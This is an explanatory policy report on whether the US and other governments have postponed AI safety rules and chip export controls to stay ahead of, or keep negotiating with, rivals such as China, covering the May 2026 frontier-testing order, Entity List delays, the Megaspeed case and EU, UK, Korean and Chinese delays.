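# Deferring AI Safety Measures for Deals or Competition with Rival Powers

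## What does it mean to defer an AI safety measure?

To defer an AI safety measure is to postpone a rule or action meant to reduce harm from AI, after a government has drafted it, announced it or heard its advisers recommend it, without deciding that the measure is a bad one. On 21 May 2026, for example, President Donald Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity because he feared it would reduce the United States' lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Governments also defer measures because of cost, lawsuits or lack of staff, but this report covers deferrals made because officials fear that a measure would upset negotiations with a rival state, give away something they could trade, or slow their own developers while the rival's carry on. The best documented cases of 2025 and 2026 come from relations between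 the United States and China.

### What governments put off

Domestic safety rules apply to a state's own developers and include pre-release testing of frontier models (the most capable at a given time), outside audits, and duties to report serious incidents. In the United States, much of this is voluntary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has agreements with leading developers to test their models before release, and that the order Trump postponed would have extended that arrangement.

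Security measures keep AI chips, models or know-how away from a rival. Most are export controls, which require a licence to sell specified goods to named countries or buyers. The United States imposed its first broad export controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* lists later additions.

International commitments are promises between states, from binding treaties to joint statements. In 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither leader made his policy depend on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. It is harder to say who has deferred an international commitment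 than who has deferred a domestic rule, because the absence of an agreement may only mean that the other side refused.

### The American and Chinese setting

According to GZERO Media, an outlet that covers world politics, the United States leads in capital and computing power, and China leads in open-source models, the integration of AI into industry and government, popular support for AI, and power generation. A country's lead in time is how long its rival would need to match its developers' current capability. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, puts American frontier systems at least several months ahead but notes that such estimates are uncertain. The gap in chips looks much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026,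 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Trade policy is the background to all of this. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, which American chip, car and defence companies need. That autumn Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, and both sides shelved those measures, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The truce also suspends some tariffs and port fees. It would have expired on 10 November 2026, but that September the two governments agreed to extend it by two months and to open a dialogue on AI, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* reports that China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and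 antimony to American buyers will stay suspended slightly longer, until 27 January 2027.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Officials will probably refuse that licence. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury decides whom to list, but Commerce publishes the additions, so it can delay listings that the other departments have approved. Other parts of the government can push back, as when the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of a chip rule that Commerce issued on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

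### Is a chip control a safety measure?

The argument for counting chip export controls as a safety measure is that they give American developers and governments more time to act carefully. Frontier models need many advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones, so American developers stay ahead if controls keep Chinese developers short of chips. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It believes that tighter controls, together with action against the copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China go best from that position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, an interview series on China and technology, that his worry about racing and his support for controls "aren't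 really opposed". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues separately that controls preserve the option for states that hold the chip supply chain to use it later for other purposes.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Its argument also has a gap, because a lead gives a government time for safety work but doesn't guarantee that the government will use it that way. In May 2026 the United States was ahead, and Trump gave that lead as his reason for not signing.

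Critics see the controls as instruments of rivalry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes them as explicitly designed to safeguard an American advantage and says that they have affected cooperation on AI. Chinese officials regard them as one more attempt to contain their country's rise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). A column in Jewish World Review argues that officials in Beijing have watched Washington use national security to justify blacklists and fear that "AI safety" could become a similar tool. Some critics also doubt that the controls buy time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an analysis that they may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Anthropic responds that finding such efficiencies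 itself takes a lot of computing power.

The critics' strong claim, that chip controls rule out cooperation, does not fit the record well. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, and the two governments agreed to their AI dialogue while the controls were in force. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep controls off the agenda of the safety talks. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favors tighter controls, as saying that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". A weaker claim, that controls make cooperation slower and more suspicious, is plausible but hard to test.

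There were a good many deferrals in 2025 and 2026 if every chip control counts as a safety measure, but few otherwise. It seems best to count delayed security measures separately and to ask whether anyone had a plan for the time each measure was supposed to gain.

### Why a government would wait

One motive for deferral is to keep the rival negotiating. Before his November 2026 summit with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said of tougher measures, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to CNA. Such a delay should end with the meeting, but the two presidents had already met twice that year and expected to meet again in December, so the same reason for waiting kept recurring.

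A government may also use a measure as a bargaining chip, holding it back or threatening it to win a concession. In a matter outside AI, Trump called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip with China". Similarly, when the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries, China suspended its rare-earth controls in return. American officials maintain that export controls are not up for negotiation, which is hard to reconcile with that exchange. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy inconsistent and says that it leaves supply-chain partners deeply uncertain about what to plan for. Chinese officials are also holding measures in reserve. After the November chip rule they threatened countermeasures and then held off, and a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said "We do have many options", according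 to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A state can also bargain by refusing to limit its own developers until its rival limits theirs.

A government can defer a measure to protect its lead over a rival even when the two are not negotiating. Its concern is that the measure would slow its own companies, by adding weeks of testing or delaying a model's release. This motive mostly leads governments to defer domestic safety rules, while diplomacy mostly leads them to defer security measures.

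### Deferral, rejection and pretext

A government that rejects a measure on its merits would not adopt it even if the rival did. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and that objection does not depend on China's conduct. Weakening a measure also differs from deferring it, because the government still acts but does less. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China for a 25 per cent fee, which loosened an export control without postponing any measure.

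Pretext is the hardest to tell from deferral. An official may cite a rival when the real aim is to spare an industry, or may have both motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued against the May order. Fortune (2026) describes him as believing that federal regulation would hurt American technology companies and make the country fall behind in a potentially existential race. Outsiders can't tell which of these beliefs led him to oppose the order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the scholar Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, there is reason to distrust the story, but a president who repeats it may still believe it.

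A decision should be called a deferral only if there is evidence that a measure was ready or recommended by advisers, that it was actually delayed, and that a stated or documented motive concerned a rival. *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a June 2026 Reuters report published by the Miami Herald, says that an interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, but that Commerce had not published the listings. The delay is on the public record, because Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had posted no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The evidence of motive is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources, who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, wanted to avoid escalating tensions with China. The bureau did not directly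 answer questions about this. The case meets all three conditions, but the motive should be described as reported, not admitted.

The same Reuters report describes a delay that does not meet the definition. In early 2025 the bureau said it would replace a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips. More than a year later it had published no replacement and was not enforcing the old rule. But there is no evidence that China was the reason, and Reuters presents the delay as part of a wider inability to issue rules.

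The evidence of motive for the May order is unusually good because Trump stated the motive himself, although there are competing explanations. The order was also better described as postponed than rejected, since the White House released a version of it on 2 June. Often it is unclear whether a measure has been postponed or rejected until the delay ends. For example, after months of warnings from national-security officials, Commerce put Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, on the Entity List in November 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

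### Why rivals find restraint difficult

Arguments about deferral draw on a few ideas from the study of conflict. One is the security dilemma, in which a state takes a step it regards as defensive, its rival cannot be sure of that and responds, and both end up less secure. American officials present chip controls as protection, but Chinese officials see them as containment and answered a round of controls in December 2024 with the minerals ban. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that talk of an "AI race" makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without appearing to concede advantage. Deferring a security measure can reduce this kind of escalation, provided the rival sees the delay as restraint rather than weakness.

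The prisoner's dilemma is harsher. Suppose that two states must each decide whether to make developers test their models for some months before release. A state that skips the tests gains ground if its rival tests, and avoids falling behind if its rival skips them too. Each therefore does better by skipping, although both would prefer a world in which both tested. Bharath Reddy, in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, sees this logic in both companies, which can't slow down because of other companies, and countries, which can't because of other countries. In a single round of this game, waiting for the rival to go first doesn't help, because the rival's restraint makes skipping the tests more rewarding. An agreement that penalises cheating would change these incentives.

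In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if, and only if, the other is restrained. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, illustrate this with the "stag hunt", a parable from Rousseau. Hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable, because no hunter gains by being the only one to switch, but everyone eats better with the stag. Babic and Wong think AI resembles this game because one country's use of a model need not prevent another's, and because both countries gain by avoiding mistakes such as a spiral of escalation.

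Whether they are right depends on how much the winner gains and for how long. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". If the first state to build it does take everything, rivals have no shared reward to gain by cooperating. If leads are temporary, a state loses less by waiting. Even Anthropic, which wants a large American lead, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

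Some safety measures are worth taking whatever the rival does, so the rival's inaction is a poor reason to defer them. A developer that catches a dangerous flaw before release, for example, protects its own country first. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that it matters far more for the United States and China to each get better at safety than to agree on identical safety steps. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the term "parallel" for this approach, in which neither side makes its testing or safeguards conditional on the other's.

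Much depends on verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification makes it possible to penalise a cheat, and in an assurance game it gives each side the confidence it needs to hold back. A government that withholds a safety rule until its rival adopts the same one needs some way to know when the rival has done so. Importers can confirm at customs that a tariff has been suspended, but a promise to test a model before release is harder to check because the work happens inside a company's own computers, where outsiders see very little.

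## Have governments delayed AI safety rules to stay ahead of a rival?

At least one government has delayed AI safety rules to stay ahead of a rival, by its leader's own account. US President Donald Trump postponed an order on the testing of frontier models on 21 May 2026, about three hours before the signing ceremony. Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order that gave the government a third as much time for testing. The European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China have also delayed AI rules, but the evidence that they did so to stay ahead of a rival is much weaker.

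### What the May draft contained

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic had given it only to a small group of partners because it feared that hackers would otherwise use it to attack critical infrastructure. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) describes growing concern among banks about such abilities. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials from several agencies negotiated the text for weeks and briefed the leading developers on it. At least two of those developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, indicated support.

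Most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences. The full text appears in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Federal agencies would have had 30 days to start strengthening their systems against cyberattacks. Within the same 30 days, the Treasury would have set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

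The controversial part was section 3, on frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, would have used classified tests to decide which models had cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then have given the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. All of this would have been voluntary, and the draft stated that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

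Press accounts of the testing period differ. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) relays a New York Times report that developers would provide models between 14 and 90 days before public release, while CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes a 90-day regime. The leaked text sets a maximum of 90 days and no minimum. It counts the days back from the release to trusted partners, which would come before any public release. The 14-day figure may have come from the negotiations, since BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials wanted to cut the period to 14 days.

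EY notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had access to some unreleased models under voluntary agreements the administration announced on 5 May. But Kahn points out that CAISI's staff do not necessarily have the security agencies' classified information or advanced cyber expertise. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that the government now felt ready to examine a model alone. The draft therefore made a modest legal change to existing practice, but potentially a larger change to what the testers could find.

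### Why Trump called it off

Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. He also worried that extra oversight could become a "blocker" while AI was bringing in investment and jobs. Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, who covered the decision for Reuters, reported that he did not say which provisions he objected to.

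A competing explanation is that the technology industry talked Trump out of signing the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk publicly denied influencing the decision and wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Semafor's sources say the push worked because Musk and others could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Freifeld and colleagues describe a worry that profits could suffer if the order slowed the release of new models or led companies to change how their models perform.

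Sacks reportedly had a more specific objection. Earlier that week he had indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing, but he then told Trump, according to a Politico story that Kahn cites, that the scheme would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. An industry source raised more practical concerns with Axios, asking why the Treasury should have a leading role in fixing security flaws, and whether a developer could still share a model with allied governments for their own tests during the 90 days the American government had it. Politico also reported that some chief executives could not attend the ceremony, which is another possible explanation.

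These accounts mostly don't exclude one another. Sacks reportedly argued that federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge, so the industry's objection may have reached Trump as an argument about China. The account that fits worst with deferral is from an Axios source, who said that Trump "just hates regulation". If that were the whole explanation, he would have been rejecting the order on its merits and using China as a pretext. But he signed almost the same text twelve days later, which would be surprising if he had rejected it. It seems reasonable to call this a deferral with a stated motive of competing with China, though it is unclear how much that motive mattered compared with the phone calls.

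A developer could have declined the tests if it thought they would take too long, so the draft threatened the American lead only if companies would feel unable to refuse. Sacks had some reason to fear that they would. According to press reports cited by Kahn, the White House had already blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, without any formal licensing rule. A week before the planned signing, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's for approving medicines, and the White House chief of staff had rebuked him for it.

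The same facts are also a reason not to cancel the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without a settled process the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case. They add that a serious AI-enabled attack would then push the White House to write rules in a hurry and probably overreach. In their view, companies that dislike regulation had more to fear from having no order than from what the order said. They seem right about predictability, though they assume that a voluntary process would replace the informal one.

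### What changed in the signed order

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs in substance from the leaked draft in only two ways. It cuts the maximum period of government access before release to trusted partners from 90 days to 30. It also requires the agencies designing the scheme to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the head of the department's standards institute, whereas the draft named only the head of the institute. The other differences are in wording, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government".

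The version Trump refused and the order he signed contain an identical clause ruling out mandatory licensing, so that clause cannot explain why he refused one and accepted the other. The law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) nevertheless counts it among the signs that the signed order took a lighter touch than earlier drafts. Neither version mentions China.

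Agencies had 60 days from signing to design the testing framework, so the delay moved their deadline by only 12 days, from 20 July to 1 August. The shorter testing period matters more because it applies to every covered model. Whether 30 days is enough depends on how long the NSA needs to find dangerous capabilities and how long software makers need to fix the flaws a model exposes. Neither text gives a reason for its figure.

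A shorter period suits both a president worried about losing the lead and companies that want to release models quickly, so the revision doesn't show which motive prevailed. It also doesn't address Sacks's reported fear that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

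Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the signed order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists keeping the United States the global leader in AI among the order's aims. Trump gave the same reason for not signing in May.

The administration kept the resulting framework confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders have little way of knowing how the government uses its 30 days or how it would have used 90.

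### From one order to regulation in general

By autumn Trump was applying the argument about China far more widely. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. When reporters asked Trump about this in Ireland the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics. He also suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, which makes the lead a substitute for safety measures instead of a reason to delay them.

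Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, took a milder position and wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", provided that the country did not lose its edge over China. Sacks instead told the executives that they had the power to slow down themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He ignored the fact that a company that stops alone may lose ground to those that carry on. But he did identify an awkward feature of the executives' position, since they were asking for restraint while setting the pace themselves.

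A day after the remarks in Ireland, Trump called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and described himself as the only guardrail the technology needed (The Irish Times, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence*, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of other governments, including Xi's.

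Yet on 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, so his objection did not extend to every safety measure. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Like the June order, it let companies decide how much to do. This is consistent with what Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May, that the administration's policy on frontier models went no further than voluntary cooperation.

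Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November went further than the remarks in May. He said the United States would not allow anything "to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. The race is therefore one of his reasons for opposing such controls, but not the only one.

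His government does accept some international commitments on AI. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Under this report's definitions, the declaration is a security commitment among friendly states, and it does not limit what American developers may build.

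None of the autumn statements meets the definition of a deferral, because Trump was not holding back a particular measure that officials had drafted or recommended. They are more useful for judging whether he was sincere in May. He said in September that whoever wins AI wins, so he probably meant at least some of what he had said about the lead four months earlier.

### Overriding state laws

The administration has also cited American leadership in AI as a reason to oppose state rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by stating that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". In March 2026 the White House proposed a national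 framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes the proposal as an appeal to Congress based on competitive advantage.

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and Congress could renew the override. Akin calls the override one of the most consequential and controversial parts of the debate over a federal framework.

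If a safety rule can cause the country to lose its lead, it matters little whether Washington or California wrote it, because a developer that wants to operate nationwide has to comply with both. To that extent, the argument for overriding state rules is consistent with the argument against the May draft. But the federal testing scheme is voluntary and expressly creates no power to license models, so overriding state rules without adopting binding federal ones would remove the main source of binding rules.

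The White House has not applied the argument consistently either. Semafor's sources say that it told OpenAI it could seek state regulation, despite the December order's threats against states that pass unwelcome laws. That permission is better explained by a dislike of particular laws, or of conflicting ones, than by a belief that state regulation in itself endangers the lead.

An override is also an unusual kind of deferral, since one level of government would be postponing another's measures. The House draft is closer to a deferral than a permanent ban would be, because it has a three-year limit. But the evidence of motive is less specific than in May, because "leadership" and "dominance" can refer to economic ambition as well as fear of China.

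### Delays outside the United States

The European Union has postponed the longest list of binding duties. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. PPC Land reports that negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to push the deadlines back. The change took effect in July. Most high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

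The European Commission's official reason for the change was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. It also presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation. American companies and the Trump administration had also pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules. Worry about falling behind the United States and China is common throughout the EU's debate on competitiveness, so rivalry was part of the context. But unfinished standards would have been a problem without any race, and the EU left its separate duties for general-purpose models in place. Postponing those duties would have been the more obvious choice if the main aim had been to help European developers catch up at the frontier.

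In the United Kingdom, an ally, the United States, is more likely than a rival to have influenced the delay. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. In 2025 ministers said they were still refining their proposals and would consult on them. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make the country less attractive to AI companies. If so, they delayed it for diplomatic and commercial reasons, not to keep Britain ahead of China. A week after the September update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

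South Korea delayed the penalties under its AI Basic Act but not the duties. The Act took effect in January 2026, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to prepare. Its stated reason was the burden on business. South Korea wants to become one of the world's leading AI powers, but that ambition is not evidence that a particular rival caused the grace period.

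China's motives are the hardest to determine. The State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. Such plans don't include reasons for omissions. Officials may have wanted to avoid slowing Chinese developers competing with American ones. They may just as easily have preferred narrow rules, which are quicker to write and revise. China has continued to issue binding rules on particular uses of AI. Without better evidence of motive, American officials can't fairly cite the missing law as proof that China is holding back safety rules to gain a competitive advantage.

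| Measure | Length of delay | Stated motive | Competing explanation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on testing frontier models | 12 days | Protecting the lead over China | Industry lobbying; Trump's dislike of regulation | Trump signed a version with up to 30 days' access instead of 90 |
| US state laws on AI model development | Three years, if Congress adopts the House draft | American leadership, in the administration's wider case for an override | Cost of complying with many different laws | Obernolte and Trahan sought comments on the draft |
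| EU duties for high-risk systems | 16 months for most; 12 for AI in regulated products | Standards not ready; cost of compliance | Pressure from the United States; fear of falling behind | New deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK frontier AI bill | More than two years since the promise | Need to refine proposals and consult | Alignment with the Trump administration; attracting AI companies | No bill in the September 2026 update; a parliamentary committee called for one |
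| South Korean fines | At least one year | Time for companies to prepare | Ambition to become a leading AI power | The duties took effect without fines |
| Chinese general AI law | Open-ended since 2025 | None in the legislative plan | Competition with the United States; preference for narrow rules | China continued to regulate particular uses |

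## Have governments held back measures to protect talks with a rival?

The United States has held back several measures against China to protect its talks with Beijing, and in November 2026 Trump defended one of the delays in public. These were security measures, such as export controls and blacklistings, not rules about how American developers test their models. The clearest benefit was a pause in China's restrictions on minerals that American manufacturers badly need. It is much less clear that the delays helped AI safety. The two governments have agreed on a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and a principle about human control of military force, but they have said very little about how any of these will work.

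### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore and a major buyer of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect it of diverting some of those chips to customers in China in violation of export controls. The Commerce and Justice Departments began looking into it in 2024, according to Republic World's *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting*, which relays reporting by CNN. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, cites a report in The Information that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with American export rules. The allegations were still under investigation in mid-November 2026.

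Officials can put a company on the Entity List before an investigation ends. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that from autumn 2025 White House and intelligence officials pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his senior advisers to list Megaspeed. Other officials warned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who reportedly held back the DeepSeek listing, about the company several times. In May 2026, before Trump's trip to Beijing, Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and national security adviser, sent Lutnick a memo about Megaspeed, but Commerce still did not list it.

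Two days after the midterm elections in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick replied that he would look into it. The Commerce Department denies the confrontation happened, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. But Bessent made the disagreement public on 13 November, telling CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the US Trade Representative and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had favoured a listing "for months, but Commerce has the pen", according to Lotz (2026), *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. By then a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put Commerce under heavy political pressure. Commerce listed Megaspeed before the end of the month,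 about a year after officials began asking for it.

### Why Commerce waited

On 16 November, Trump told reporters that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing, but only because acting sooner meant "you could have a blow-up with China". He added that relations with China were very good. This is better evidence of motive than there is for the DeepSeek delay, which only unnamed sources have explained. It isn't conclusive, because Trump was defending a subordinate after the fact and did not claim to have ordered the delay. But Curi and Caputo's sources gave the same reason several days earlier, and Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that Lutnick had told senior White House officials that export regulations would stoke the trade war.

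One of two competing explanations is that Commerce was protecting Nvidia. The New York Times reported that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. It also reported that when officials wanted Oracle, an American cloud company, to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent, Kessler relayed Lutnick's objections. Cancelling the deal would have halted a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, so concern for Nvidia's sales would explain the objections at least as well as concern for diplomacy would.

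The other explanation is that Lutnick disagreed with the policy. According to The Washington Post, he argued that the United States benefits if China continues to rely on American AI technology. If that was his reason, he opposed tight controls on their merits rather than deferring them. But the argument applies much better to legal sales than to suspected smuggling, because the government can't license, take a fee from or later stop sales of chips that a middleman ships in secret.

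On balance, the Megaspeed case meets the definition of a deferral. Four agencies had recommended the measure, Commerce delayed it, and the president cited the rival's likely reaction. Commerce may also have had commercial motives.

The delay probably did some harm, but how much is unknown. If the $7.5 billion figure is right, Megaspeed sent an average of a little over $300 million worth of chips to China each month. The published total doesn't show how much was sent after autumn 2025, and the investigations may already have made the company more careful. A later listing can't bring back chips sent in the meantime, whereas a government can delay a tariff and still get much the same effect.

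It is even harder to say what the United States gained. Nobody has named a concession that China made in return for the delay, and the two governments could hardly have negotiated one openly, because the United States would have been trading away enforcement against smuggling. Trump claimed only that the delay avoided a quarrel. That may be true, but there is no evidence to show whether the two countries would have quarreled without it.

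### An open exchange: the Affiliates Rule

The suspension of the 50% Affiliates Rule was a more orderly deferral, because both governments announced it, gave it an end date and got something from it.

Before the rule, the Entity List generally applied only to organisations that Commerce had named. A listed company could keep buying American technology through a legally separate subsidiary until officials found and listed the subsidiary too. Commerce issued the rule in September 2025 to close this gap. It automatically extends the restrictions to any company that is at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed organisations. The rule covers every technology subject to the list, not only AI chips, and gives exporters the extra work of finding out who owns their customers.

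China's rare-earth controls followed within two weeks, and under the Busan truce each side suspended its measure for a year. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that Commerce has now moved the end of its suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China's pause on additional rare-earth controls and the truce's tariff relief expire on the same day.

This arrangement has two advantages over the Megaspeed delay. American manufacturers can tell whether rare earths are arriving, so the government would soon know if China broke its side of the deal. Officials also have to decide again by a fixed end date, whereas Commerce could have left Megaspeed off the list indefinitely without announcing a decision.

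The exchange looks less favourable given that China adopted the rare-earth controls after the Affiliates Rule. By suspending the rule, Washington mostly recovered access it had enjoyed a few weeks earlier. In return, it let subsidiaries of blacklisted companies keep buying for fourteen months. Washington may have had little choice if it could not yet withstand the loss of Chinese minerals. The Straits Times reports that Chinese export controls helped to make it back down in the 2025 trade war, and cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite.

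### The H20 and H200 chips

The administration has also used chip sales in negotiations. The H20 is a weaker processor that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export controls. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. That July it reversed course and said it would grant the licences. Lutnick said the administration had included the chip in its trade deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

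By the Commerce Secretary's account, then, the administration used the H20 as leverage in negotiations. The case also makes it harder to count chip controls as safety measures, because the administration imposed the restriction on national-security grounds and then withdrew it for a commercial return, without claiming that the security problem had gone away.

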